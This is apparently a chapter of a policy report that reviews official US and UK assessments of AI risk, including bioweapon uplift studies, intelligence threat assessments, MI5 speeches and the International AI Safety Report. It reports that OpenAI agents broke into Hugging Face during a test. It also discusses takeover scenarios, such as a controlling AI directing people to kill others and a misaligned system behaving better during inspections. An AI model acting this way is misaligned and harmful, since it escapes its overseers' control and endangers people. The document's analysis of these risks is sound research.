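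Pielke also liked how the government had organised the work. He contrasted it with the National Climate Assessment, which he said the White House had run under the influence of political appointees and activists. RAND's distance from politicians is an advantage, but it does not make up for a thin literature, and the AI chapter had the thinnest. Pielke also suggested that the government update the assessment every year or two, which would suit AI especially well. The Act's ten-year cycle suits supervolcanoes, but AI will have gone through many generations of models by the time the next report is due in 2033.

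### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 RAND published a separate study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which addressed how an AI system could kill everyone, a question the 2024 team had left as a thought exercise. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers examined nuclear war, the creation and release of pathogens, and malicious geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate to cause harm).

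Killing everyone is much harder than causing a catastrophe. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. The 2024 assessment notes that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. Reaching even that point would mean killing about 99.99994 percent. The survivors would include people on remote islands and in other places hard for an attacker to reach.

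ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, thought AI-caused extinction highly unlikely but not impossible. He and his colleagues considered pandemics a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear war or climate change. Vermeer did not want to stop AI research but called for stronger safety measures and planning. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he wrote that pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible concerns to him than "AI doom".

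The Sociable summarises what an AI system would need to do great damage: someone would have to program it to cause harm, give it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. Governments can monitor the second and third conditions, because people decide how much access and authority a system gets. The first is too narrow, because a misaligned system could cause harm without being programmed to do so.

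A harder objection, posted with Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, is that an AI system that had permanently taken control would not need to kill everyone at once. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. It could deal with the 800,000 survivors of a first attack later. This is a good reply to anyone reassured by the difficulty of killing everybody at once. But it assumes that the system has already taken control and can keep it, and the 2024 RAND team found no compelling evidence for that step.

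## Threats to the homeland: weapons, infrastructure and the Department of Homeland Security

RAND's researchers thought that AI might help an attacker design a pathogen but that the attacker would still have to make it. By the time they published, another part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had studied this problem more closely. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the department 180 days to evaluate whether people could misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which trains and equips police and federal agents to detect such weapons, carried out the evaluation. According to MeriTalk, the office completed its 24-page study in late April 2024 and DHS released it on 21 June.

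### Whom the office consulted

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required DHS to consult experts from the Energy Department, AI laboratories, universities and outside organizations that evaluate models. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that her staff had talked to every major language model developer, as well as allied governments, trade associations and think tanks. They then circulated their findings among other federal agencies several times. The study therefore comes closer to an agreed government view than the Gladstone report.

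The report focused on chemical and biological weapons. Callahan explained in FedScoop's *DHS official* that models can learn a good deal of chemistry and biology from the public internet, while nuclear research tends to stay on closed or classified networks. The Energy Department was writing a separate, classified report on nuclear threats.

The office had an interest in showing that the subject mattered, because it had recently faced closure. Callahan said on the podcast that the study demonstrated the office's value. But she also said that working on the study had left her less worried, which one would not expect from an official trying to inflate a threat.

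### Which steps AI might ease

An attacker has to find the relevant knowledge, choose or design an agent, obtain materials, produce the agent and deliver it. The office thought AI could help most with the knowledge and the design. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports that public AI tools could make it easier to get information on the composition, development and delivery of weapons. Access to a laboratory remained a hurdle, but the office worried that attackers might get around it by ordering experiments, possibly anonymously, from "cloud labs" that serve remote customers.

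Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) called the study a "stark warning" and quoted its statement that widespread access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland". A week later Callahan said on the podcast that AI "has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". Both statements can be true, since the study describes what may happen and Callahan was describing mid-2024, but someone who read only the news story could easily have missed the difference.

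Callahan told FedScoop that people compared ChatGPT to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder. She thought it would probably take three to five years before AI's help on the screen might lead to real weapons, and hoped making them would still be hard then. Her estimate points to 2027 to 2029, so it is too early to judge it.

MITRE (2024), a non-profit organization that does research for the US government, found that chatbots were easy to use but in some circumstances no more helpful to researchers than an ordinary web search. Specialized biological tools could do more but were harder to use, so if this is right, the people who most needed help in 2024 were the least able to use them.

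### Where opinions differed

Some chemical and biological models had high failure rates and produced fabricated information, but the office expected further development to make them more accurate. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports that AI experts were less sure, because some errors may be harder to fix than others and may even be central to how the models work. The disagreement matters for security because a novice who follows a wrong instruction may never find out why the experiment failed. Errors offer less protection against a trained biologist, who can recognize many of them.

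Developers also differed in how they tested their models for dangerous knowledge. According to Callahan, some hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their usual security staff, and others asked the government to examine their models. The office considered this inconsistency itself a risk.

Many national security officials were especially worried about open models. Callahan saw arguments on both sides and said open models had not been the study's focus. She cared more about what information a model had learned, whether or not its developer published the weights.

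### Guidance instead of rules

The president had asked for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing" AI models, including requirements for safety evaluations. The office mostly recommended guidance. It wanted the government to help keep sensitive data about pathogens and toxins out of public databases that developers might use to train models. It also proposed standard test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", as quoted in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

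Under other proposals, suppliers of high-risk tools would check who their customers were, and the government would oversee remote laboratories more closely. Developers would protect their model weights from theft and let outsiders test models before release. Scientists who accidentally created something dangerous could report it without fear of prosecution.

None of this was binding. In Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, an interview for GZERO Media, Callahan said her office was not asking for new powers or regulations at first, but might do so later if it found gaps in existing law. She cited her superior, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas, as saying that regulation tends to be backward-looking and may not keep up with technology.

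Her own experience is a reason to doubt that voluntary measures are enough. In the early 2000s she worked with companies that had promised to follow voluntary rules for online advertising. Each company interpreted the rules in its own way, and she said on the podcast that the result was "a race to the bottom". She concluded that AI developers needed clearer common standards. But she also recalled that the advertising scheme had no real enforcement mechanism, and clearer standards would not provide one. She suggested that developers who broke their voluntary commitments might face penalties under existing law, but that possibility is a weak basis for controlling mass-casualty weapons.

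Callahan called the office's general approach "pathway defeat". An attacker has to complete every step towards a weapon, so the authorities can stop the attacker by blocking any one step. But they have to do this for every attacker, which is presumably what Callahan meant when she told an audience at Georgia Tech that "the bad guys only have to be right once".

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

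In 2024, officials had little direct evidence on whether a chatbot helps an untrained person in a laboratory. Most public studies had asked people to plan an experiment or find information. The few that involved laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

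The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use ordinary internet resources such as Google and YouTube. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone and received goals but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

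The main measure of success was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the sequence. This difference could easily be due to chance.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded against five without, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

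Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They found that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean that AI made no difference. They estimated an 85.5 percent probability that AI gave at least some benefit. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because the researchers had not planned it in advance, but it does suggest that a very large benefit, such as a fivefold increase, was unlikely.

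Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. With more than eight weeks, some of that progress might have led to completed tasks.

The chatbots were least useful for finding exact genetic sequences and the right materials, which they often got wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

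Overall, the trial supports the office's view that physical work was the main obstacle. It also fits Callahan's claim that AI had not yet made weapons easier to create, at least for novices working alone with mid-2025 models. It provides much less evidence about newer models or people who already have laboratory skills.

### Why well-resourced attackers may gain more

Developers have since described their models in more worrying terms. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

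Anthropic's statement and the trial are compatible, partly because the models are about a year apart and, more importantly, because the same advice can be much more useful to someone who can act on it.

Suppose an attacker needs both the right plan and the skill to carry it out, and that AI raises the chance of having the right plan from 50 to 90 percent. A novice with a 5 percent chance of doing the laboratory work correctly would go from a 2.5 to a 4.5 percent chance of success. A trained team with an 80 percent chance of doing it correctly would go from 40 to 72 percent. AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.8 in both cases, but it adds 2 percentage points for the novice and 32 for the team. In a trial the size of the one in 2025, the novices would produce about two successes without AI and three or four with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

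These numbers are invented, and the argument works only if the trained team lacks some knowledge that AI can supply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI, and that AI's effect on the risk varies by scenario. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and outsiders cannot check its statement as easily as a published trial.

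The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) quotes a more sceptical expert, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Jennifer Doudna, who said in June 2026 that she was not seeing chatbots "coming up with a brand-new idea" in biology. Her point counts against the fear that AI will invent new pathogens, but an attacker could copy a known one instead.

If physical work stops most attackers, governments have a strong reason to keep it difficult. In June 2026 a group of scientists and companies asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Bills before Congress would create a national network of cloud laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service. The network could be very useful to science, but it would also make it more important to oversee remote laboratories, as DHS recommended in 2024.

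### Risks to critical infrastructure

The 2023 order also gave the federal agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors, such as electricity and transport, 90 days to assess the risks of using AI there, and required them to repeat the assessment at least once a year. On 29 April 2024 DHS (2024) announced safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, had developed three categories of risk for the guidelines.

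The table lists the categories with examples from Security Intelligence. DHS did not make loss of control a separate category, so the last column is an interpretation of where it would belong.

| DHS category | Examples | Loss of control that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | AI-assisted hacking, automated physical attacks, deception of staff | Someone releases a system designed to resist control |
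| Attacks targeting AI systems | Manipulating an algorithm, interrupting a service | A saboteur alters a system so that its operators can no longer correct it |
| Failures in AI design and implementation | Faults in planning, operation or maintenance | Operators stop supervising a system, or a misaligned system resists them |

Most loss of control would fall under design and implementation failures. That category suits passive loss of control, for which training, maintenance and regular practice at manual control are sensible responses.

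The category is less suitable for active loss of control, because a misaligned AI system, unlike a faulty valve, might behave better during an inspection.

An AI system can also attack without a human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. For Hugging Face, this was an attack using AI, while for OpenAI it was a failure of design or implementation. A company that prepares separately for hostile people and for faulty software could easily overlook this combination. The Energy Department divides the risks similarly, into unintentional failures, attacks against AI, hostile uses of AI and compromise of the AI supply chain, according to Dark Reading's *Feds*.

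The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 17 of the sector assessments and reported in December 2024 that none had evaluated the level of risk. All 17 identified uses of AI, and 16 proposed ways to reduce the risks. But ten made no attempt to match these measures to particular risks, and the other seven did so only in part.

RAND had declined on principle to give probabilities because it considered the evidence on AI too thin. The sector agencies had practical reasons for their omissions, including the 90-day deadline. GAO also blamed DHS's initial guidance. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover how likely each risk was. An electricity company reading an assessment without likelihoods could learn that hacking and faulty software were both possible, but not which to spend money on first.

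### The Homeland Threat Assessments

DHS also issues a yearly Homeland Threat Assessment to inform the public and local officials about the most pressing dangers to the country. In the 2024 edition, DHS warned that foreign governments were using AI to improve the translations in their influence campaigns, according to Security Magazine. This is a deliberate misuse of AI, but on a far smaller scale than the attacks in the weapons study.

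DHS had published its 2025 Homeland Threat Assessment by early October 2024 (Edwards, 2024). Facilities Management Advisor began its summary with the terrorism threat, which DHS expected to "remain high" over the coming year.

The 2025 edition was still the latest public one in March 2026, when The Independent's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026) reported that none had appeared under the new administration. The 2025 edition was older than every model in the 2025 laboratory trial. In *Leaked Doc*, Klippenstein wrote that he had obtained a draft of the 2026 edition, which was marked for official use only and focused on domestic terrorism.

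## Intelligence judgements: annual threat assessments and official warnings

In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies released their Annual Threat Assessment, which surveys dangers to the country. It is the closest thing the public has to an agreed American intelligence view of AI. Britain publishes no close equivalent, and British judgements on AI come mainly from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on threats to computer networks, and from the annual speech by the head of MI5.

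### How agencies reach a judgement

If a senator wants to know whether China is about to invade Taiwan, analysts collect relevant information, including intercepted messages, reports from human sources, satellite pictures and newspapers. They decide how far to trust each source, consider other explanations and draft a conclusion. Analysts at other agencies then read the draft and object if their own information supports a different conclusion.

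In the United States, the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), prepares the annual threat assessment. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), the council worked with every intelligence agency and the wider government on the 2026 edition, using information available up to 14 March. The agencies concluded that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027.

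Coordinating an assessment helps agencies catch mistakes, because one agency may know that another's source is unreliable. It also favours wording that no agency objects to. Eighteen agencies can more easily agree that people should stay in control of AI than on how likely a loss of control is.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US analysts' work, also requires them to separate what they know from what they assume, and to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, while confidence describes how good the evidence for a judgement is. After tossing a coin ten thousand times, someone can say with high confidence that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. An analyst who has heard about a planned attack from one untested source might think the attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement. Because readers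 often confuse the two, the directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence.

The distinction is especially important for AI. An analyst might reasonably call a loss of control within ten years "unlikely" but have low confidence in that judgement because the evidence is thin. A reader who remembered only "unlikely" would think the agencies knew much more than they did.

### What "likely" means

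Agencies adopted fixed vocabularies because ordinary words misled people. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

The directive and its British counterpart, the probability yardstick, now tie each term to a range.

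| US term | Probability (%) | UK term | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5 | Remote chance | 0–5 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 | Highly unlikely | 10–20 |
| Unlikely | 20–45 | Unlikely | 25–35 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 | Realistic possibility | 40–50 |
| Likely | 55–80 | Likely | 55–75 |
| Very likely | 80–95 | Highly likely | 80–90 |
| Almost certain | 95–99 | Almost certain | 95–100 |

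An event with a 78 percent chance is "likely" on the American scale but falls into a gap between "likely" and "highly likely" on the British one. The scales differ more at lower probabilities. If analysts in both countries gave an event a 42 percent chance, the Americans would call it "unlikely" and the British "a realistic possibility", and a journalist might wrongly report that they disagreed.

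A fixed vocabulary also makes analysts accountable. If an agency calls a hundred things "likely" on the American scale, between 55 and 80 of them should happen. Checking this requires a long record of judgements, not just one. The American agencies have mostly written about the dangers of AI without giving probabilities, so those statements can't be tested.

### From ChatGPT to the rivalry with China

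In the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment, published a few months after ChatGPT's release, US intelligence agencies warned that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were spreading faster than companies and governments could set norms or prevent dangerous outcomes. In 2024 they reported that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence campaigns. In 2025 they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030.

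The 2023 warning was about a technology advancing faster than the rules for it, whoever built it, while the other two were about a rival state's actions. The 2025 judgement was also easy to make with confidence, because the Chinese government had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The 2026 edition's section on "technological challenges" begins with AI, followed by quantum computing. The agencies call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and report that armies have used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. They say it could also help design weapons, assist both attackers and defenders in cyber operations, and give drones more autonomy.

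Two of the fifteen sentences on AI are about human control. In the first, the agencies write that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In the second, which follows the list of military and intelligence uses, they write that these applications need careful engineering to "mitigate risk of AI autonomy before they are broadly deployed". In that context, "AI autonomy" most naturally refers to a drone or targeting system that acts without proper human direction. It could also cover a model that escapes from its developer, but the agencies don't mention this possibility.

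Neither sentence gives a probability for a loss of control. The agencies could have written both whether they thought it almost certain or almost impossible, just as someone can believe it is essential to keep a nuclear reactor cool without thinking a meltdown likely. They did make predictions on other subjects. They expected the number of missiles able to strike the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and thought cyber attackers would "almost certainly" continue their operations.

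Six of the fifteen sentences are about leadership and competition between countries. The agencies describe China as the most capable competitor and say that leadership gives the United States "first-mover advantage". Seeking that advantage conflicts with their advice to reduce the risks before deploying AI widely, since a country that takes time over safety may not move first. Gladstone AI had described companies facing the same conflict. The agencies do not say which aim should take priority.

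In their 2026 threat assessment, the US intelligence agencies named organized crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction as their top concerns for the homeland, but not AI. Press coverage made AI look more prominent than it was. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called it a major subtheme and noted that the agencies had left out disinformation. Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) is closer to the text. It interprets the agencies as treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power, with China as the chief rival.

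### What Tulsi Gabbard told the Senate

Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March 2026. In her prepared statement (ODNI, 2026), she went further than the written report, saying that people had to remain in control of any machines that may "autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

This comes much closer to active loss of control, because the machine itself does the harm. Gabbard gave no example and no probability beyond the word "may". The statement formally represents the view of all the agencies, but the phrase is not in the AI section they had agreed on, so it is weaker evidence of what their analysts believed.

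She said more about weaponization, warning that AI would "likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain". She described a case from August 2025 in which hackers used an AI tool to steal data and extort money from government bodies, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. On the American scale, "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 percent, which seems low because the acceleration had already begun.

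### "Runaway AI" in *Global Trends 2040*

Five years earlier, in March 2021, the National Intelligence Council had published *Global Trends 2040*, part of a series that came out every four years and looked about twenty years ahead. A short passage on existential threats, meaning those that could damage life on a global scale, listed "runaway AI" beside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The council described such events as unlikely but very harmful, difficult to forecast and expensive to prepare for. It recommended thinking about them in advance to help societies survive them.

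The passage does not explain how AI might run away or estimate how likely this was. It also did not commit the other agencies, because *Global Trends* gave the council's own perspective instead of a view coordinated with them. Still, it shows that American intelligence analysts knew of the idea before ChatGPT and thought it belonged on a list with nuclear war.

*Global Trends* was meant to help policymakers imagine the world of 2040, so it had room for dangers that might never appear, while the annual threat assessment helps officials decide what to worry about now. In August 2025 ODNI announced that it was closing the group that wrote *Global Trends*, which left the agencies without a regular public report in which a danger like runaway AI would naturally come up.

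### Does the agencies' silence mean that the danger is exaggerated?

In September 2026 the journalist Ken Klippenstein drew a bolder conclusion from the annual assessment, arguing that the agencies saw AI as something that "simply magnifies threats that are already there" and that they were basically right (Klippenstein, 2026, *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*). He quoted the two sentences about human control and a third, in which the agencies expect AI and quantum computing to have a significant impact on national security. He called these the "sum total" of what the agencies had to say about the dangers of AI. They had written nothing about human extinction, superintelligence or a machine uprising.

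Part of Klippenstein's case is strong. Almost everyone in the debate has something to gain. Companies that keep their models private might benefit from licensing rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow, while the same rules would hurt people who promote open models. Intelligence agencies have an interest in reporting new dangers, which bring them money and attention, and Klippenstein acknowledges that they tend to exaggerate threats. If even they aren't warning about extinction, their silence is stronger evidence than an AI company's would be.

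His count, though, omits the agencies' statement at the start of the technology section that AI and quantum computing "open up new risks across the spectrum of domestic and national security interests". The word "new" is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI only magnifies existing threats. He also does not mention Gabbard's testimony.

How much weight to give the agencies' silence about extinction depends mainly on whether they would have written about it if they had thought it a real danger. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that AI does and does not pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that the agencies would mention such a risk only one time in five if it existed, because it is outside their usual business, and one time in twenty if it did not. The probability of silence is then 80 percent if the risk exists and 95 percent if it does not. After finding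 no mention of the risk in the assessment, the reader should lower its probability from 50 percent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46 percent. If the agencies would instead mention a real risk four times in five, the reader should lower it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95), or about 17 percent.

The first case is probably closer to the truth. The introduction limits the assessment to the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year". Most of it is about foreign states, terrorists and criminals, while the companies most likely to lose control of a frontier model are largely American, and watching them is not the job of foreign intelligence agencies. The agencies also stopped collecting information for the report in March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The public sees only the unclassified version, and the agencies offer to give policymakers more in a classified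 setting.

Politics also affects what the assessment covers. Gabbard told the senators that it followed the priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy. Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, criticised another omission, climate change. The agencies mention extreme weather, but as an indirect cause of migration. An omission can reflect what an administration wants to read about, rather than a judgement by analysts that the subject is harmless. Less than two years earlier, RAND's assessment for DHS had found that the risk from climate change was increasing.

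However, the one-year horizon does not fully explain why the assessment has no paragraph on runaway AI. The missile forecast runs to 2035. The agencies also devote several paragraphs to a quantum computer that could break current encryption, though no country has built one and the agencies cannot say when one will arrive. The introduction expressly includes threats where attention now "may help head off greater threats in the future". Analysts who considered runaway AI as pressing as quantum codebreaking could have given it a paragraph too.

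The omission therefore supports a modest version of Klippenstein's conclusion. In March 2026 the agencies had probably not agreed that an AI-caused catastrophe was among the most serious threats of the coming year. They probably also had no information they were willing to publish about a foreign government close to losing control of a powerful system. These inferences don't extend far into the 2030s and reveal little about laboratories in California.

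Klippenstein also infers too much from the word "magnifies". He cites RAND's description of AI as adding "entropy and chaos" to existing problems, and reads it as a reason for calm. But a technology that only magnifies an existing threat can still be extremely dangerous, as one that doubled the chance of nuclear war would be. He is right that propaganda, hacking and biological weapons are older than AI, but the danger depends on how much worse AI makes them, and the annual assessment contains no estimate of that.

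### British forecasts of AI-assisted hacking

The NCSC's assessments cover a narrower subject and contain more definite predictions. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected most of the increase to come from improvements to familiar methods, such as more convincing fraudulent emails. Unskilled criminals would gain because AI made basic attacks easier. More sophisticated uses would be available mainly to groups with money, expertise and good training data, and were unlikely to appear before 2025.

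The centre looked further ahead in May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It expected AI to shorten the time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attacks that exploit it, leaving defenders less time to install a fix. It also expected a growing divide between organizations that kept up and a large number that did not. It considered advanced attacks automated from start to finish unlikely before 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part.

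A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested that last forecast, because no human hacker directed the OpenAI agents that carried it out. Whether it contradicts the forecast depends on what counts as an attack. The NCSC was assessing hostile states and criminals, and nobody at OpenAI had wanted its agents to break into another company. The break-in is still a strong reason to doubt the forecast's premise that such operations would need skilled people.

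Even if the forecast failed, "unlikely" may have been the right word. About three in ten of the events that British analysts call "unlikely" should happen. UK analysts also used the word in 2023 about full automation of hacking by 2025, which did not happen, and one miss in two forecasts is unremarkable. A company that faces a 30 percent chance of a new kind of attack within two years ought to prepare for it, though readers tend to treat "unlikely" as "no need to prepare".

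Both assessments treat AI as a tool used by human attackers. They were written for people who defend networks, and that purpose did not yet require considering whether an AI system might act against its own developer. MI5 took up that question in October 2025.

### MI5 and systems that evade control

*MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), the full text of Sir Ken McCallum's speech of 16 October 2025, is mostly about threats from people. It begins with terrorism and continues with Russia, Iran and China. McCallum supported each part with figures from MI5's own work. MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage terrorist plots since the start of 2020. MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran in a single year, and the number of people under investigation for working on behalf of foreign states had risen by 35 percent.

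McCallum raised AI near the end of his speech, as "one last risk I can't ignore". He first said that MI5 had already seen would-be terrorists trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and foreign states using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks. He also explained how his own officers used it, for instance to search large collections of images for one that shows a gun. He then turned to the possibility that future AI systems, acting on their own, might "evade human oversight and control".

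He gave no cases or figures for this risk and used none of the terms on the probability yardstick. He argued that AI kept getting more capable, that it could cause harm without meaning to, and that ignoring this would be reckless. Anyone could have made this argument without access to secrets, so although the speech is good evidence that MI5 had begun to take loss of control seriously, it adds very little to what outsiders already knew about the risk.

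McCallum's warning was still influential. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted it in a question he tabled for debate in the House of Lords in January 2026, asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. The House of Lords Library told peers that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, they would pose a significant risk of doing so. The Library's summary is more informative than McCallum's warning, but the head of MI5 gets more attention.

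McCallum returned to the subject a year later, in a speech on 13 October 2026 that covered threats ranging from hostile states to AI (Reuters, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026). He announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, according to *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026). He also said that AI was "supercharging" the country's cyber security problems and that terrorists were already using it to improve their ability to attack.

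The Romanian news site Gândul gives a fuller account, based on Reuters and Sky News, in *Șeful MI5 avertizează că teroriștii ar putea obține arme biologice*. McCallum warned that terrorists might use AI to develop deadly new biological weapons. He also said that people had never before faced something clever enough to out-think them. He called this a truly new situation that deserved the attention it was getting, including from MI5.

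In 2025 he had stressed his optimism about technology and the danger of hype. By 2026 MI5 had set up a centre to study the problem, and committing money and staff is a better sign of concern than a paragraph in a speech. This followed a summer in which AI agents had broken out of their tests, though the centre will also study conventional threats from terrorists and hackers.

McCallum's point about history also explains why intelligence agencies find this risk so hard to assess. They are good at discovering what people intend by listening to them, recruiting their associates and comparing their behaviour with earlier cases. These methods don't work on an AI system that nobody has built yet. MI5 therefore depends on much the same research and model tests as everyone else for evidence about what such systems might do.

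The speech, given a month after Klippenstein wrote, also counts against his argument. If the American agencies' silence is evidence that the danger is exaggerated, then a public warning from the head of a closely allied service is evidence that it is not. Both are weak evidence, because neither the American agencies nor McCallum gave a probability for a loss of control.

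## Reviews of the research: the International AI Safety Report and California's expert panel

The International AI Safety Report is the most ambitious official summary of the published research on loss of control. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit agreed to support it, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. California's governor asked a smaller group of academics for a similar review to inform the state's policy on frontier AI.

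### Who writes the report and who can change it

The series began in May 2024 with an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), to which 75 experts contributed. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. The team published two shorter updates between these editions, the second of which was *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) in November 2025.

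The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and staff at AISI run the secretariat with Mila, a Quebec research institute where Bengio works. More than thirty people wrote the text. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and companies, civil society groups, senior researchers and a panel nominated by governments then received a full draft. The writers considered the comments but kept "full discretion" over the content, so government nominees could not remove sentences they objected to. Bengio kept companies out of the process in 2024 to avoid conflicts of interest, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reviewed the 2026 edition.

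Government delegates approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line, but no government approves any part of the International AI Safety Report. Governments therefore have much less power to weaken its unwelcome findings, though they can ignore them more easily because they never agreed to them.

The nominees' influence also seems to have shrunk. In 2024 Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach consensus among them, and an annex recorded any remaining objections. Neither full edition has such an annex, so readers can no longer tell whether a government's nominee objected to something. By November 2025 the panel "provided technical feedback only", according to Bengio and colleagues. The 2026 edition lists 29 of the 30 countries that had nominated members in January 2025. It doesn't list the United States, home to most of the companies whose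 models the report covers.

The International AI Safety Report does not recommend specific policies, though this rule is hard to keep. In 2024 Bengio and his co-authors concluded that the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need" to put resources into addressing the risks, which is a vague recommendation. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, reported that the 2026 edition recommends using several layers of protection. That edition says only that such layers make risk management more robust, but a reader could easily take this as advice.

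### Loss of control in three editions

The table shows how the main statements changed.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What loss of control means | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
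| Current systems | No significant risk | Lack the necessary capabilities | Lack the necessary capabilities but show early signs of some |
| Expert opinion | From implausible to likely | From implausible to likely within several years | From implausible to likely enough to deserve attention |
| Future progress | Slow to extremely rapid | Slow to extremely rapid | Anything from a halt to human-level AI or better by 2030 |

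In May 2024 the case for worrying relied heavily on mathematical proofs. Several researchers had proved a formal version of the Gladstone report's power-seeking argument for many idealised agents, but most of these proofs assume that an agent's goal is chosen at random. Developers strongly influence what a model learns to pursue, so Bengio and his co-authors thought it unclear how far the results apply to real systems. They also noted that better training methods had made some of the more capable recent models easier to control.

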